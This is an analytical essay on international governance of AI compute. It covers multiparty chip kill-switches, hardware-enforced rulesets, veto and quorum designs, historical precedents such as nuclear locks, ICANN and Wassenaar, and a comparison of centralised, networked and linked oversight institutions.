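In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, proposed that industrial AI hardware should contain a module that lets it run only if it receives a signature every week from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies should have no military ties. The signatures wouldn't name a device, so that the bodies would have to authorize all the chips or none and couldn't single anyone out. The module could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain.

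Buterin would prefer to make people legally liable for the harm AI causes, and proposed the signatures in case something stronger proved necessary. The aim would be to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two if AI came close to causing a catastrophe. Until then, he argued, the ability to pause would do developers little harm. He also liked that exceptions would be hard to make, because he considered militaries the most likely source of a disaster and expected ordinary laws to exempt them.

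This design makes it pointless to bribe a keyholder to stop a competitor's chips, since the briber's own chips would stop too. However, it can't stop one recklessly run cluster without also stopping the chips a hospital uses to read scans. Keyholders would hesitate to use it for anything less than a worldwide emergency, as Buterin presumably intends.

A shutdown would harm some people more than others, even if it treated all chips equally. Any of the three bodies could cause one in any week by refusing to agree. A body whose members own many AI chips would think hard before refusing, but one whose members own few would have much less to lose. Buterin described the scheme as a stopgap because he expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

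### Signing the rules instead

A third approach is for the authorities to sign rules that the chips then apply automatically. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a protective case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could prove facts about the chip's work to outsiders. It could also enforce a ruleset, for example by blocking the training of a model above a certain size unless the model passed safety checks. Control of the ruleset could range from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states.

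Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how states might share that control. In their basic design, every member of a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules expires after a set time, such as three months. If the approvers can't agree on a new one, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the old one.

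Requiring consensus among approvers protects each one from rules the others might write against it. It also lets the approver least worried about a risk limit how strict the rules can become. Adding approvers strengthens the protection but tends to make the rules looser and slower to change. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver, which would give them a stake in the system without adding many vetoes.

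The main alternative is a supermajority, where a change needs k of n votes. Some states could have more votes than others, and even a large multinational company might bargain for a vote. If a change needs 7 of 10 votes, a state with 4 votes can block it alone. (Aarne and Petrie say blocking takes n − k votes, which would be 3, but the other 7 votes would then be enough to pass the change.) Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a blocking share, because the other voters could otherwise slow down a type of chip that mainly one state uses. States that couldn't predict who would be outvoted might accept the risk, since a supermajority could also restrain a country that was becoming too powerful.

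Expiry dates make everyone adopt the latest rules, but a failed negotiation could then lock every device. The option to extend the old rules is meant to prevent this, but if one approver's signature is enough, that approver could publicly agree to stricter rules and then quietly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If an extension needs two of three approvers, any two can refuse to sign and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest holding the approvers' keys in devices that can't sign two conflicting versions, though nobody has worked out the details.

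Aarne and Petrie also describe a fallback ruleset, which a chip would adopt when its current rules expired, and compare it to a bill of rights. Small clusters could always run any computation, and some uses that the authorities had once approved could stay permitted permanently. An expired ruleset would then inconvenience most users, but it would still be a serious loss for anyone developing the most advanced AI. Aarne and Petrie think a fallback ruleset would be very hard to build into early versions.

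Rules could also limit future rules. States might want to forbid any rule that targets a particular country, but such a ban is hard to define precisely enough for a processor to apply. A "ratchet", under which rules can only become more permissive, would be easier to implement. Designers could make updates voluntary, since owners would accept only those that gave them more freedom. A ratchet would prevent many future abuses, but it would also prevent states from tightening the rules in response to a newly discovered danger. It suits governments that start with very strict rules after a serious accident and relax them as they learn more.

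| Proposal | What the keyholders sign | Who must sign | What happens without agreement | Whom a refusal affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | One training run | Every party | The run doesn't start | One developer |
| *d/acc* | A weekly permission for all chips | Three international bodies | All the chips stop | Everyone at once |
| Aarne and Petrie | A new set of rules | Every approver, or a majority to extend the old rules | The old rules continue, or chips lock or fall back | Everyone who would gain from the change |

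### Whether rivals would keep to the agreement

Critics of international agreements on AI often say that one side would cheat. Aarne and Petrie test this with a model of two rival blocs that have already made an agreement.

1. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc.

2. If one bloc breaks it, the other eventually finds out and does the same, and they race to develop AI. Winning the race is worth w. Losing is worth nothing, and neither is a catastrophe.

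3. The race ends in catastrophe with probability d. If it doesn't, the bloc that cheated first wins with probability p.

4. Cheating is therefore worth w(1 − d)p on average. The agreement is stable if this is less than 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 0.1, the agreement is stable as long as p is below 0.74. A bloc would have to think itself almost three times as likely to win as to lose before it cheated. But if winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 0.56, and a bloc that thought its chances only slightly better than even would be tempted to cheat. With winning still worth 2, increasing the risk of catastrophe to a third would raise the limit to 0.75.

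If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, neither bloc will cheat, even if it is sure of winning. By the inequality, this threshold is 1 − 1/w. Aarne and Petrie give it as 1/w, which is too low when winning is very valuable. For example, if w is 4 and d is 0.3, their threshold implies that the agreement is safe, but a bloc certain of winning the race would expect 2.8 from cheating.

The result also depends on treating defeat by a rival as equal to a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If defeat has a value of 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in the first example drops from 0.74 to about 0.68. Their figure for the risk of catastrophe relies partly on a survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the probability of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. However, the model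 depends on what governments believe the risk is, which may differ from the researchers' estimates.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that chips which enforce rules may make an agreement less stable than chips which only help states verify each other's conduct. When a state catches a rival cheating under a verification agreement, it can respond immediately. Under enforced rules, its own chips would keep following the agreement while the rival's didn't. This is a serious argument against the strictest form of shared control.

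The model also leaves out deadlock, because its blocs can only comply or cheat and never have to agree on changes to the rules. An agreement could pass this test and still fail because its members couldn't adapt it to new technology.

### What exists in 2026

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that nobody had built even a prototype of an AI chip that needs signatures from several governments. It rated this kind of multiparty control "speculative", the lowest of its four feasibility ratings. The open questions included how to choose the signatories and what to do if one doesn't respond. The paper rated off-switches and remote disabling slightly higher, as plausible ideas that still need research. It cites one estimate that meters on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to reach enough chips.

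Some of the parts needed for shared chip controls already exist. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points to Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licences to unlock functions of a chip they already own. Nvidia's H100 chips can prove their identity cryptographically, and researchers have used this to demonstrate location checks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Space on the chip doesn't seem to be an obstacle, since Petrie calculates that 10,000 of his licence-checking circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Producing a design that rival governments all trust will probably be harder.

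Proposals for AI treaties often include ways to stop chips remotely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which four include kill-switches, four require an authority's approval before training, and three include chips that need renewable licences. It assesses only whether such measures are technically feasible and leaves out objections about sovereignty, which may be decisive because many states won't accept chips that a foreign government can turn off.

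American legislation is moving towards tracking chips. The Chip Security Act would require location checks, make chip makers report suspected diversion, and have the Commerce Department study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. None of these measures would give another country a share of control over the chips. If the study eventually leads to an off-switch under American control, sharing that control may become harder, because the United States would be giving up a power it already had.

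### Nuclear locks and the internet's master key

Sastry and colleagues cite permissive action links as a precedent. These are locks that the United States began installing on its nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, at first mainly on those stationed in Europe. Arming a weapon requires the right code and more than one authorised person, but all of these people answer to the same president. The locks show that a government can prevent an officer from acting alone, which is much easier than getting rival governments to share control.

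People who need a weapon to work quickly may also resent a lock on it. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that the Air Force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros for years so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

The Thor missiles that the United States stationed in Britain from 1959 to 1963 are a closer parallel. A British officer held the key to launch the missile and an American officer held the key to arm its warhead, so each government had a veto. But the two countries were close allies facing the same enemy, and the arrangement lasted only a few years.

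The best working example of a quorum is probably the one that protects the internet's root zone, the master list at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. A master key signs the keys that are used to sign this list, so that computers can detect forged entries. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps the master key in secure devices at two sites, in California and Virginia. Seven volunteers from around the world are assigned to each site, and at least three of them must take part before staff can use the key. Another seven volunteers hold shares of what is needed to restore the key from a backup, and any five of them are enough.

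ICANN holds a public key ceremony about four times a year, and each normally produces signatures for about the next three months. In February 2020 a ceremony started four days late because a safe wouldn't open. That April the pandemic kept most of the volunteers at home, so several sent in the physical keys to their safe boxes, and the staff produced nine months of signatures in one session. The system kept working because it needed only some of the volunteers and could build up a reserve. A chip scheme could copy both features, although with a large reserve of signed permissions, the keyholders couldn't stop anything soon.

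These volunteers check that ICANN follows the procedure, and they have no say over which names appear on the list. They have little to gain by refusing, and if the signatures expired, computers that check them would be unable to reach much of the internet. Governments that controlled chips would have strong views about how people should use them, and some might gain a great deal from refusing.

### Why rules get stuck

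A veto player, as the political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term, is anyone who must agree before the status quo can change. He argues that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows or their aims move further apart. Suppose the three authorities from the discussion of forum-shopping are veto players. They prefer strictness levels of 3, 5 and 8, and each accepts a new rule only if it is at least as close to its preferred level as the current rule is.

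If the current level is 1, the three authorities can agree to raise it, but only up to 5, because the authority that prefers 3 would rather keep 1 than go above 5. If the current level is 4, they can't agree on any change, because the authority at 3 rejects anything stricter and the other two reject anything looser. No level from 3 to 8 can be changed once it is in place. If two votes out of three were enough, the authorities at 5 and 8 could raise the level from 4 to as much as 6.

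Adding a fourth authority that prefers 6 doesn't change what the other three can agree on, since its preference lies between theirs. Adding one that prefers 1 means that no level from 1 to 8 can be changed by unanimous agreement. The danger of deadlock therefore depends less on the number of authorities than on how much the most extreme ones disagree. Deadlock is not always bad, because vetoes block abusive restrictions as well as necessary ones.

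In 1988, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf described a "joint-decision trap" in West German federalism and the European Community. Decisions at the higher level needed unanimous or nearly unanimous agreement from the governments below, and if those governments couldn't agree, the old policy continued. Governments that benefited from an outdated policy, such as costly farm subsidies, could therefore block reform. They could also block any change to the voting rule.

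Chips could make the trap worse because, in Petrie's design, the public keys are part of the circuits. Even if every government agreed to replace a keyholder, the change might have to wait for a new generation of chips. If technically possible, designers should include a way for the keyholders to replace one another. They would then have to decide how many keyholders must agree to a replacement, and whether the one facing replacement has a vote.

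The recurrent stalemates that Vincent Ostrom acknowledged in 1973 would be harder to escape with chips that need every authority's signature. In most polycentric systems, people blocked by one authority can at least try another, or act first and defend themselves in court, but these chips would rule out both.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement after 2022

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996, is a group of 42 countries that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technologies whose export they will control. It works by consensus, and Russia is a member. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many other members tried to deny it advanced technology, but they still needed its consent to add anything to the lists. The group has made some updates since then, but members have accused Russia of blocking most of the important proposals.

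The other members responded to the deadlock by adopting their own controls. Japan and the Netherlands introduced controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023. In September 2024 the United States imposed controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking technology, and exempted many exports to countries that adopted similar controls. In 2025 the European Union added items to its own control list that Wassenaar hadn't been able to approve. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the American rule of November 2026 lets Washington add countries to the five where shipments of certain advanced computing items now need a licence. Washington doesn't need any other government's consent to do this.

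Russia's veto didn't cause all of this. The United States aimed its main chip controls at China, which isn't a member of Wassenaar, and some American allies might have opposed those controls in any case. The United States was also pressuring the Netherlands and Japan. Still, Wassenaar's members might have agreed on at least some of the later controls if one hostile member hadn't been able to block them.

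This deadlock did limited damage because when Wassenaar's members disagree, the old list stays in force and each country can still control more than the list requires. But the countries best able to use that freedom were the ones with the most power over the supply of chips. The deadlock therefore gave the United States more influence, while companies had to follow several national lists that didn't quite match.

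### Who gains when nobody agrees

Wassenaar's default rule lets governments act alone, but a chip that checks signatures could require several governments to sign. Suppose three governments hold keys and all three must sign each week to keep the world's AI chips running. The chips in their countries earn $5 billion, $3 billion and $0.1 billion a week.

If the chips stop without agreement, the third government has the strongest bargaining position because it has the fewest chips and loses very little by refusing. John Nash's standard solution to bargaining problems would here divide the gains from agreement equally, giving each government $2.7 billion of the $8.1 billion total. The first would pay $2.3 billion a week and the second $0.3 billion, and the third would receive $2.6 billion for signing, which costs it nothing. Real governments would be more likely to demand trade concessions or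 access to technology than cash, and they might not divide the gains equally.

Aarne and Petrie mention that a group of states could use the power to hold up the system to win a fairer share of AI's benefits or a higher standard of safety. A poor country might never get these by asking. But a government that wanted a neighbour's territory could use the same power, and countries without a key would suffer from a shutdown without being able to bargain.

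Now suppose that the chips keep running unless all three governments agree to stop them. The first government hosts a reckless project that earns it $1 billion, and the other two would together pay up to $4 billion to end the danger. The host can refuse to agree until they pay it between $1 billion and $4 billion. If the project had needed all three governments' consent to begin, the other two would have refused unless they received at least $4 billion, which is more than the project earns.

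If bargaining succeeds, the project ends under either rule, and the default determines only who pays. But governments may not trust each other's figures, or may be unwilling to pay a rival for behaving responsibly. Bargaining then fails, and the default determines whether the project goes ahead.

| Default rule | Who gains from deadlock | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chips stop | Keyholders that depend little on AI chips | One keyholder threatens all users |
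| Chips keep running | Keyholders that host risky projects | Each keyholder shields its own |
| The old rules continue | Whoever benefits from the old rules | Rules don't keep up with new risks |
| Chips switch to a fallback ruleset | Ordinary users, and states that want to slow frontier AI | Developers still face threats |

### Reducing a keyholder's leverage

A fallback ruleset can greatly reduce the value of a threat. If chips still earned 90% as much after the approvers failed to agree, only $0.81 billion a week would be at stake in the example above, and the third government's payment would fall from $2.6 billion to $0.26 billion. But the lost 10% might include all the most advanced research, so the governments that cared most about winning a race would still be under pressure.

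A quorum also prevents one keyholder from stopping everything alone, but it lets the others outvote that keyholder. If two of three keyholders must agree, each government has to trust that the other two won't combine against it. States that see each other as enemies may refuse to join on those terms, as Aarne and Petrie expect. Some may still accept a quorum for extending rules they have already agreed to, while keeping a veto over new ones.

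Another reply is that deadlock is sometimes the right outcome. Aarne and Petrie consider an arrangement in which any approver can halt the development of advanced AI. The rationale is that everyone bears the risk, so everyone's consent should be necessary. Such a veto seems more reasonable for a new kind of training run than for software a hospital already uses. Putting research and everyday services on different chips would therefore help, because the veto could then apply only to the research chips. Even then, a few large states would be consenting on behalf of everyone else.

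The most useful reply may be to set a different default for each shared power, depending on which mistake would be worse. Everyday computing could continue unless several authorities agreed to stop it. Aarne and Petrie describe a design in which a licence from any one of several major states keeps a device running, so it stops only if all of them refuse. The largest new training runs could require approval from most keyholders before they start. Each state could then protect its existing data centres from a hostile majority, but couldn't use that protection to start a much more dangerous project.

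A host can still shield a dangerous project that is already running, and in an emergency, the training run may finish while a keyholder is consulting its ministers. One answer is to let any two keyholders pause a single large run for a few days, after which it resumes unless a wider quorum agrees to extend the pause. Two hostile governments could abuse this too to delay a rival, but an honest developer would lose only a few days instead of its whole business.

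## One agency, a loose network or a linked system

The faults of polycentric oversight should be weighed against those of whatever would replace it. Suppose a company plans a very large training run in one country, on chips that another country licensed, and a serious mistake could harm people anywhere. Governments could organise oversight of the run in roughly three ways.

- A single international agency writes the rules, inspects the data centre and reports violations. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants.
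- In a loose network, national institutes and companies exchange test methods and results when they choose to, and each government decides for itself what to do about the run.
- In a linked system, national authorities keep their own powers but accept some minimum rules, have to share certain information, and agree in advance how to settle disputes.

Only the linked system clearly meets Vincent Ostrom's later definition of polycentric governance, because it has shared rules.

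### An inspectorate for AI

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes four institutions that build on one another. National regulators would require companies to report large training runs and assess the risks beforehand. An International AI Agency would make the national rules consistent, monitor compliance and help more countries benefit from advanced AI. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would bar countries from importing the most advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation. Finally, the United States and its allies would train the largest models in a joint project with companies.

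The agency would start small. National institutes would first test models and share their methods, and governments would turn those methods into common standards at AI summits. The agency would then check compliance, initially by comparing what companies had promised with what outside testers found. Inspections of data centres would come last. The IAEA also grew gradually. Its first safeguards, around 1960, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. By 2024, the IAEA had 178 member countries.

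Belfield answers three criticisms of the nuclear comparison. One is that inspectors can't check software the way they check uranium, and he replies that they can monitor the hardware used for training. Another is that the IAEA has failed, but he says most assessments find it remarkably successful.

The third criticism is that governments don't agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons in 1957. In 2024 Belfield saw a "remarkable degree of agreement" among the main states and expected tests of new models to supply more evidence. This reply is less convincing now. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The main incentive for joining in Belfield's plan is access to advanced chips. Washington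 controls most exports of these chips, so the plan can't work as designed without American support.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger system called a Compute Pause Button. Governments would set binding limits on the size of training runs and might also cap chip production, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets annual quotas for controlled drugs. Al Ramiah and colleagues think voluntary measures would fail because countries and companies could gain too much by breaking them. Yet they accept that the international body running their chip registry might have no formal power over sovereign states. It would flag violations, and national regulators and suppliers would decide how to respond.

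The IAEA has the same weakness. Its inspectors helped expose undeclared nuclear work in Iran and false declarations by North Korea, but only governments can impose penalties, often through the UN Security Council, where five countries each have a veto. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The five countries the treaty recognises as nuclear powers let the agency inspect only the civilian facilities they choose to offer. An AI agency on this model might well exempt the United States and China from inspection.

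An "IAEA for AI" would therefore be less centralised than it sounds. Belfield also discusses a rival proposal, in which the international body would mainly certify countries instead of monitoring individual companies and clusters. This arrangement would be close to a linked system.

### The case against a single centre

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) examined earlier international regimes in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* They found that a central body can carry more political weight and save everyone the expense of following many forums. But it can also be slow and brittle, and it has to choose between strict rules, which discourage countries from joining, and mild ones, which achieve little. They concluded that a well-designed body could help, but that getting stuck with a bad one might be worse than having none. In Guey and colleagues' summary of the paper, fragmentation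 has drawbacks but also benefits, because competing forums can experiment and adapt.

In *Network Architecture for Global AI Policy* (2025), Cameron Kerry and colleagues at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued for many overlapping groups of governments, companies and researchers. They thought it was too early to consolidate AI governance, and that no single body had the knowledge or capacity to govern a technology that changes this fast. Their argument is good when the aim is to learn how to test models, but weaker when somebody has to stop a training run, because a group that meets to compare methods usually can't give orders.

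Networks also burden the companies they are supposed to guide. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites datasets of more than 200 American laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 international standards. Companies don't know which of these to follow or whom to hire to check that they comply. The report recommends that rule-makers deliberately make their rules overlap and agree, partly to stop companies from choosing the most favorable venue. Google's charitable arm funded the report, and big companies like simpler rules, but small companies would probably benefit more from them. Governments that followed this advice would turn a loose network into a linked system.

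Maas has since written a 600-page book on the subject, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*. Reviewing it in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) complains that Maas keeps explaining what "we" should do without identifying who has both the power and a reason to do it. States control markets and infrastructure, while a few companies decide what to build and when to release it. When the United Nations discussed the matter in 2024, Chesterman writes, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. He thinks it takes a crisis to create major international institutions, as it took two world wars to create the League of Nations and the UN.

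Chesterman's objection applies to all three designs, but least to the network, which requires the least of its participants. The objection also suggests a reason to work out the details of a linked system early, since governments in a crisis will probably adopt whatever plan is ready.

### Commercial AI and rival state programmes

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions with no clear hierarchy. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, argues that the idea fits commercial AI fairly well, because regulators meet engineers, outside groups audit products, and most of them share some commitment to transparency. The idea doesn't fit rival states' military and intelligence programmes. The American and Chinese militaries hide their capabilities, pursue opposed aims and have no means of checking each other, so they aren't overlapping authorities with a common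 problem. On this view, better institutional design won't bring them together. Max expects cooperation on commercial AI to continue alongside an arms race.

Max's main evidence for this coexistence is the European Union's relationship with Russia, where trade and energy supplies survived years of political crisis after 2014. But Europe cut most of its energy trade with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which weakens the example. Security concerns can suddenly override commerce, and cooperation on commercial AI may be more fragile than he suggests.

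He may also be too pessimistic about rivals. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites to confirm that the missiles were gone. But that treaty collapsed in 2019, and counting missiles is easier than finding out what a chip is computing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that even the location or capacity of a data centre could reveal strategic secrets. One of its suggestions is a neutral data centre that rivals would build and guard together. Experts disagree about whether chips themselves could provide the checks. The most optimistic estimate that developing this would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it can't be done.

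Max's objection applies to the single agency as much as to the linked system. Any of the three designs would probably begin with commercial compute and leave out military clusters, which may be the most dangerous.

### What governments have built so far

Today's arrangements are closest to the loose network. Geith and colleagues (2025) coded more than a hundred institutions involved in governing AI and, according to Guey and colleagues, found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and little division of labour. Countries' participation is also uneven. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that seven countries had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while about a hundred had joined none.

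The main network of overseers consists of government AI institutes, including those of Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore. It first met in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Guey and colleagues, who use the old name, score 15 AI bodies and agreements on whether they have a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The network gets three points out of five, and they rate its membership as the narrowest of the 15. Its members can develop better tests together, but membership gave Britain no right to see American models when the White House delayed British access in September.

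The United States and China have begun to talk as well. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported on 26 September that they would hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They had already held a first session during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the two presidents promised more cooperation at the Shenzhen summit in November but announced no breakthrough. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

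Such a channel could be very useful if an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid and Washington had to convince Beijing that it wasn't an attack. But it might not work yet. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text defines an incident and who would staff each end. Nothing announced so far gives either country the right to inspect the other's data centres. Still, the two governments are discussing the military uses that Max thought hardest to govern jointly.

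On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries went further and called for an international body to oversee AI systems with advanced hacking abilities. The body would set standards for containing such systems and keep a registry of serious security incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, a Reuters report. The signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, considered voluntary commitments inadequate. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, didn't sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and don't point to a threat to humanity's existence. Even if he is right, the body could still be useful, because engineers in other fields learn from shared accident records and common standards. It would be a single agency with a narrow job, and could fit inside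 a linked system.

An earlier appeal shows how little such letters can achieve alone. In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to put enforceable "red lines" for AI into effect by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* predicted that American opposition would probably prevent concrete results. With weeks left before the deadline, the American president repeated that opposition in Shenzhen.

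### How the designs compare

The ratings below are judgements, and they assume that each design works roughly as its supporters intend.

| Failing | Single agency | Loose network | Linked system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Mixed: it can afford experts, but a company needs to capture only one body | Poor: members rely on what companies agree to show them | Good: a captured member can't silence the others, unless one pressure reaches them all |
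| Abuse by an overseer | Poor: whoever controls the agency gains influence over every member country | Mixed: the network can't give orders, but its strongest member can still act alone | Good: a restriction needs several consents and then expires |
| Forum-shopping | Good: the same rules and inspectors apply in every member country | Poor: each member sets its own standard | Mixed: minimum rules limit leniency, but enforcement still varies |
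| Gaps | Mixed: it can add up a customer's use across countries, but may miss whatever its charter leaves out | Poor: members share only what they want to | Good: members must pass on warnings, and somebody must answer them |
| Deadlock | Mixed: inspectors can work without a vote, but governments must agree on penalties | Mixed: members can act alone, but joint action needs everyone's consent | Mixed: a tie-breaker helps if members obey it |

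The linked system looks best of the three, but partly because nobody has run one for compute. Its failures are still guesses, while historians can list the IAEA's from more than sixty years of inspections. It is also the most complicated option. A government worried mainly about forum-shopping could reasonably prefer a single agency. A government that doubted anyone would join a single agency or a linked system could start with the loose network, which already exists.

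### A linked system at work

Suppose six authorities, each from a different country or bloc, jointly oversee training runs above an agreed size. Each has its own inspectors and may set stricter rules at home. A panel of three arbitrators, independent of all six, breaks ties. A developer wants to train a large model in Johor.

1. The developer notifies the Malaysian authority, and the cloud company confirms the notification before it provides any chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers a reporting system of this kind technically feasible.

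2. Any authority may raise an alarm without asking the others. One might notice, for example, that the developer has rented far more chips than it declared. The Malaysian authority then has three days to reply and must admit a mixed team of inspectors. The run continues in the meantime.

3. Each authority records its findings before seeing anyone else's. They then share everything and vote, and four votes out of six are enough to restrict the run. Malaysia has to enforce the decision. If it refuses, the members that supply chips stop sending new ones.

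4. If the vote is three to three, the arbitrators have a week to decide.

5. A restriction expires after 30 days unless the authorities renew it by the same procedure. Their joint power to restrict anything expires after five years unless their governments renew that too.

As in the earlier examples, suppose each authority decides wrongly with probability 0.2, whether the run is dangerous or harmless, and that their errors are independent. All six would then miss a dangerous run with probability of about 0.00006, but at least one would raise a false alarm about a harmless run with probability 0.74, so an alarm alone shouldn't stop a run.

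The vote is more accurate. The table assumes that the arbitrators also have a 0.2 probability of error. It compares the vote with a strong single agency that makes a quarter as many mistakes as each of the six.

| Who decides | Dangerous run continues | Harmless run restricted |
|---|---|---|
| One strong agency | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Four of six, and a tie means no restriction | 0.099 | 0.017 |
| Four of six, and the panel breaks ties | 0.033 | 0.033 |

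Without the panel, a dangerous run continues about one time in ten, because half the votes are enough to protect it. Adding the panel has the same effect as adding a seventh vote. It cuts this risk by two-thirds but doubles the risk to harmless runs.

Expiry protects developers against abuse. If the authorities restrict a harmless run by mistake, they would have to repeat the mistake a month later to prolong the restriction. But a dangerous project also gets a new chance to escape restriction every month. A restriction needs 11 renewals to last a year, and if each has a 0.033 chance of failing, the probability of a lapse during the year is about 0.31. The authorities could instead make the first term 30 days, the second 90 days and the third a year. The restriction would then need only two renewals in the first year, which would reduce the probability of a lapse to about 0.07.

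Each vote is independent of earlier ones in these figures. In practice, an authority captured in March will probably still be captured in April, so a wrongful restriction may last longer than calculated, and a justified one may be less likely to lapse.

### Where it could still fail

A common cause would undo much of the benefit. With the same 0.1 common cause as in the earlier examples, the probability that a dangerous run continues rises from 0.033 to about 0.105. The strong agency would then be the better choice, as long as the same pressure couldn't reach it.

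Voting in blocs is another danger. If three members always side with Washington and three with Beijing, every important vote ends in a tie and goes to the three arbitrators. They would then have the power of a single agency, with a much smaller staff. The members could draw new arbitrators by lot for each case, from a list that both blocs had approved. This would make it harder to arrange a bribe in advance, but the blocs might never agree on the list.

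The authorities may also be too cautious to raise an alarm. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a surprise inspection of another. No member did so in the first 25 years after the treaty took effect in 1997, perhaps because each feared that others would retaliate or that the inspectors would find nothing. Automatic alarms would help because an inspection would follow whenever a customer's computing use passed a set threshold, without any government having to accuse another.

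The strongest member might ignore a vote. The threat to withhold chips works against Malaysia but is much less convincing against the United States. If five authorities voted to restrict a training run in Texas, the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could in theory cut off chipmaking machines and new chips. But Taiwan depends on American weapons for its defence, and the chips already in Texas would keep running. A system that restrained every country but one might still prevent some disasters, but it would also entrench that country's lead and give others good reason to refuse to join.

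Finally, governments would almost certainly demand an exemption for military clusters, and a company in trouble with the authorities could ask its government to declare its project military. Max describes a related strategy, in which states keep programmes on the border between commercial and military AI to use the resources of both. The members could require each government to declare the total number of chips in its exempt sites, without saying where the sites are or what they are used for. Inspectors couldn't fully verify this figure, but they could compare it with sales records, and the other members would see from a sudden jump that the exemption was growing.
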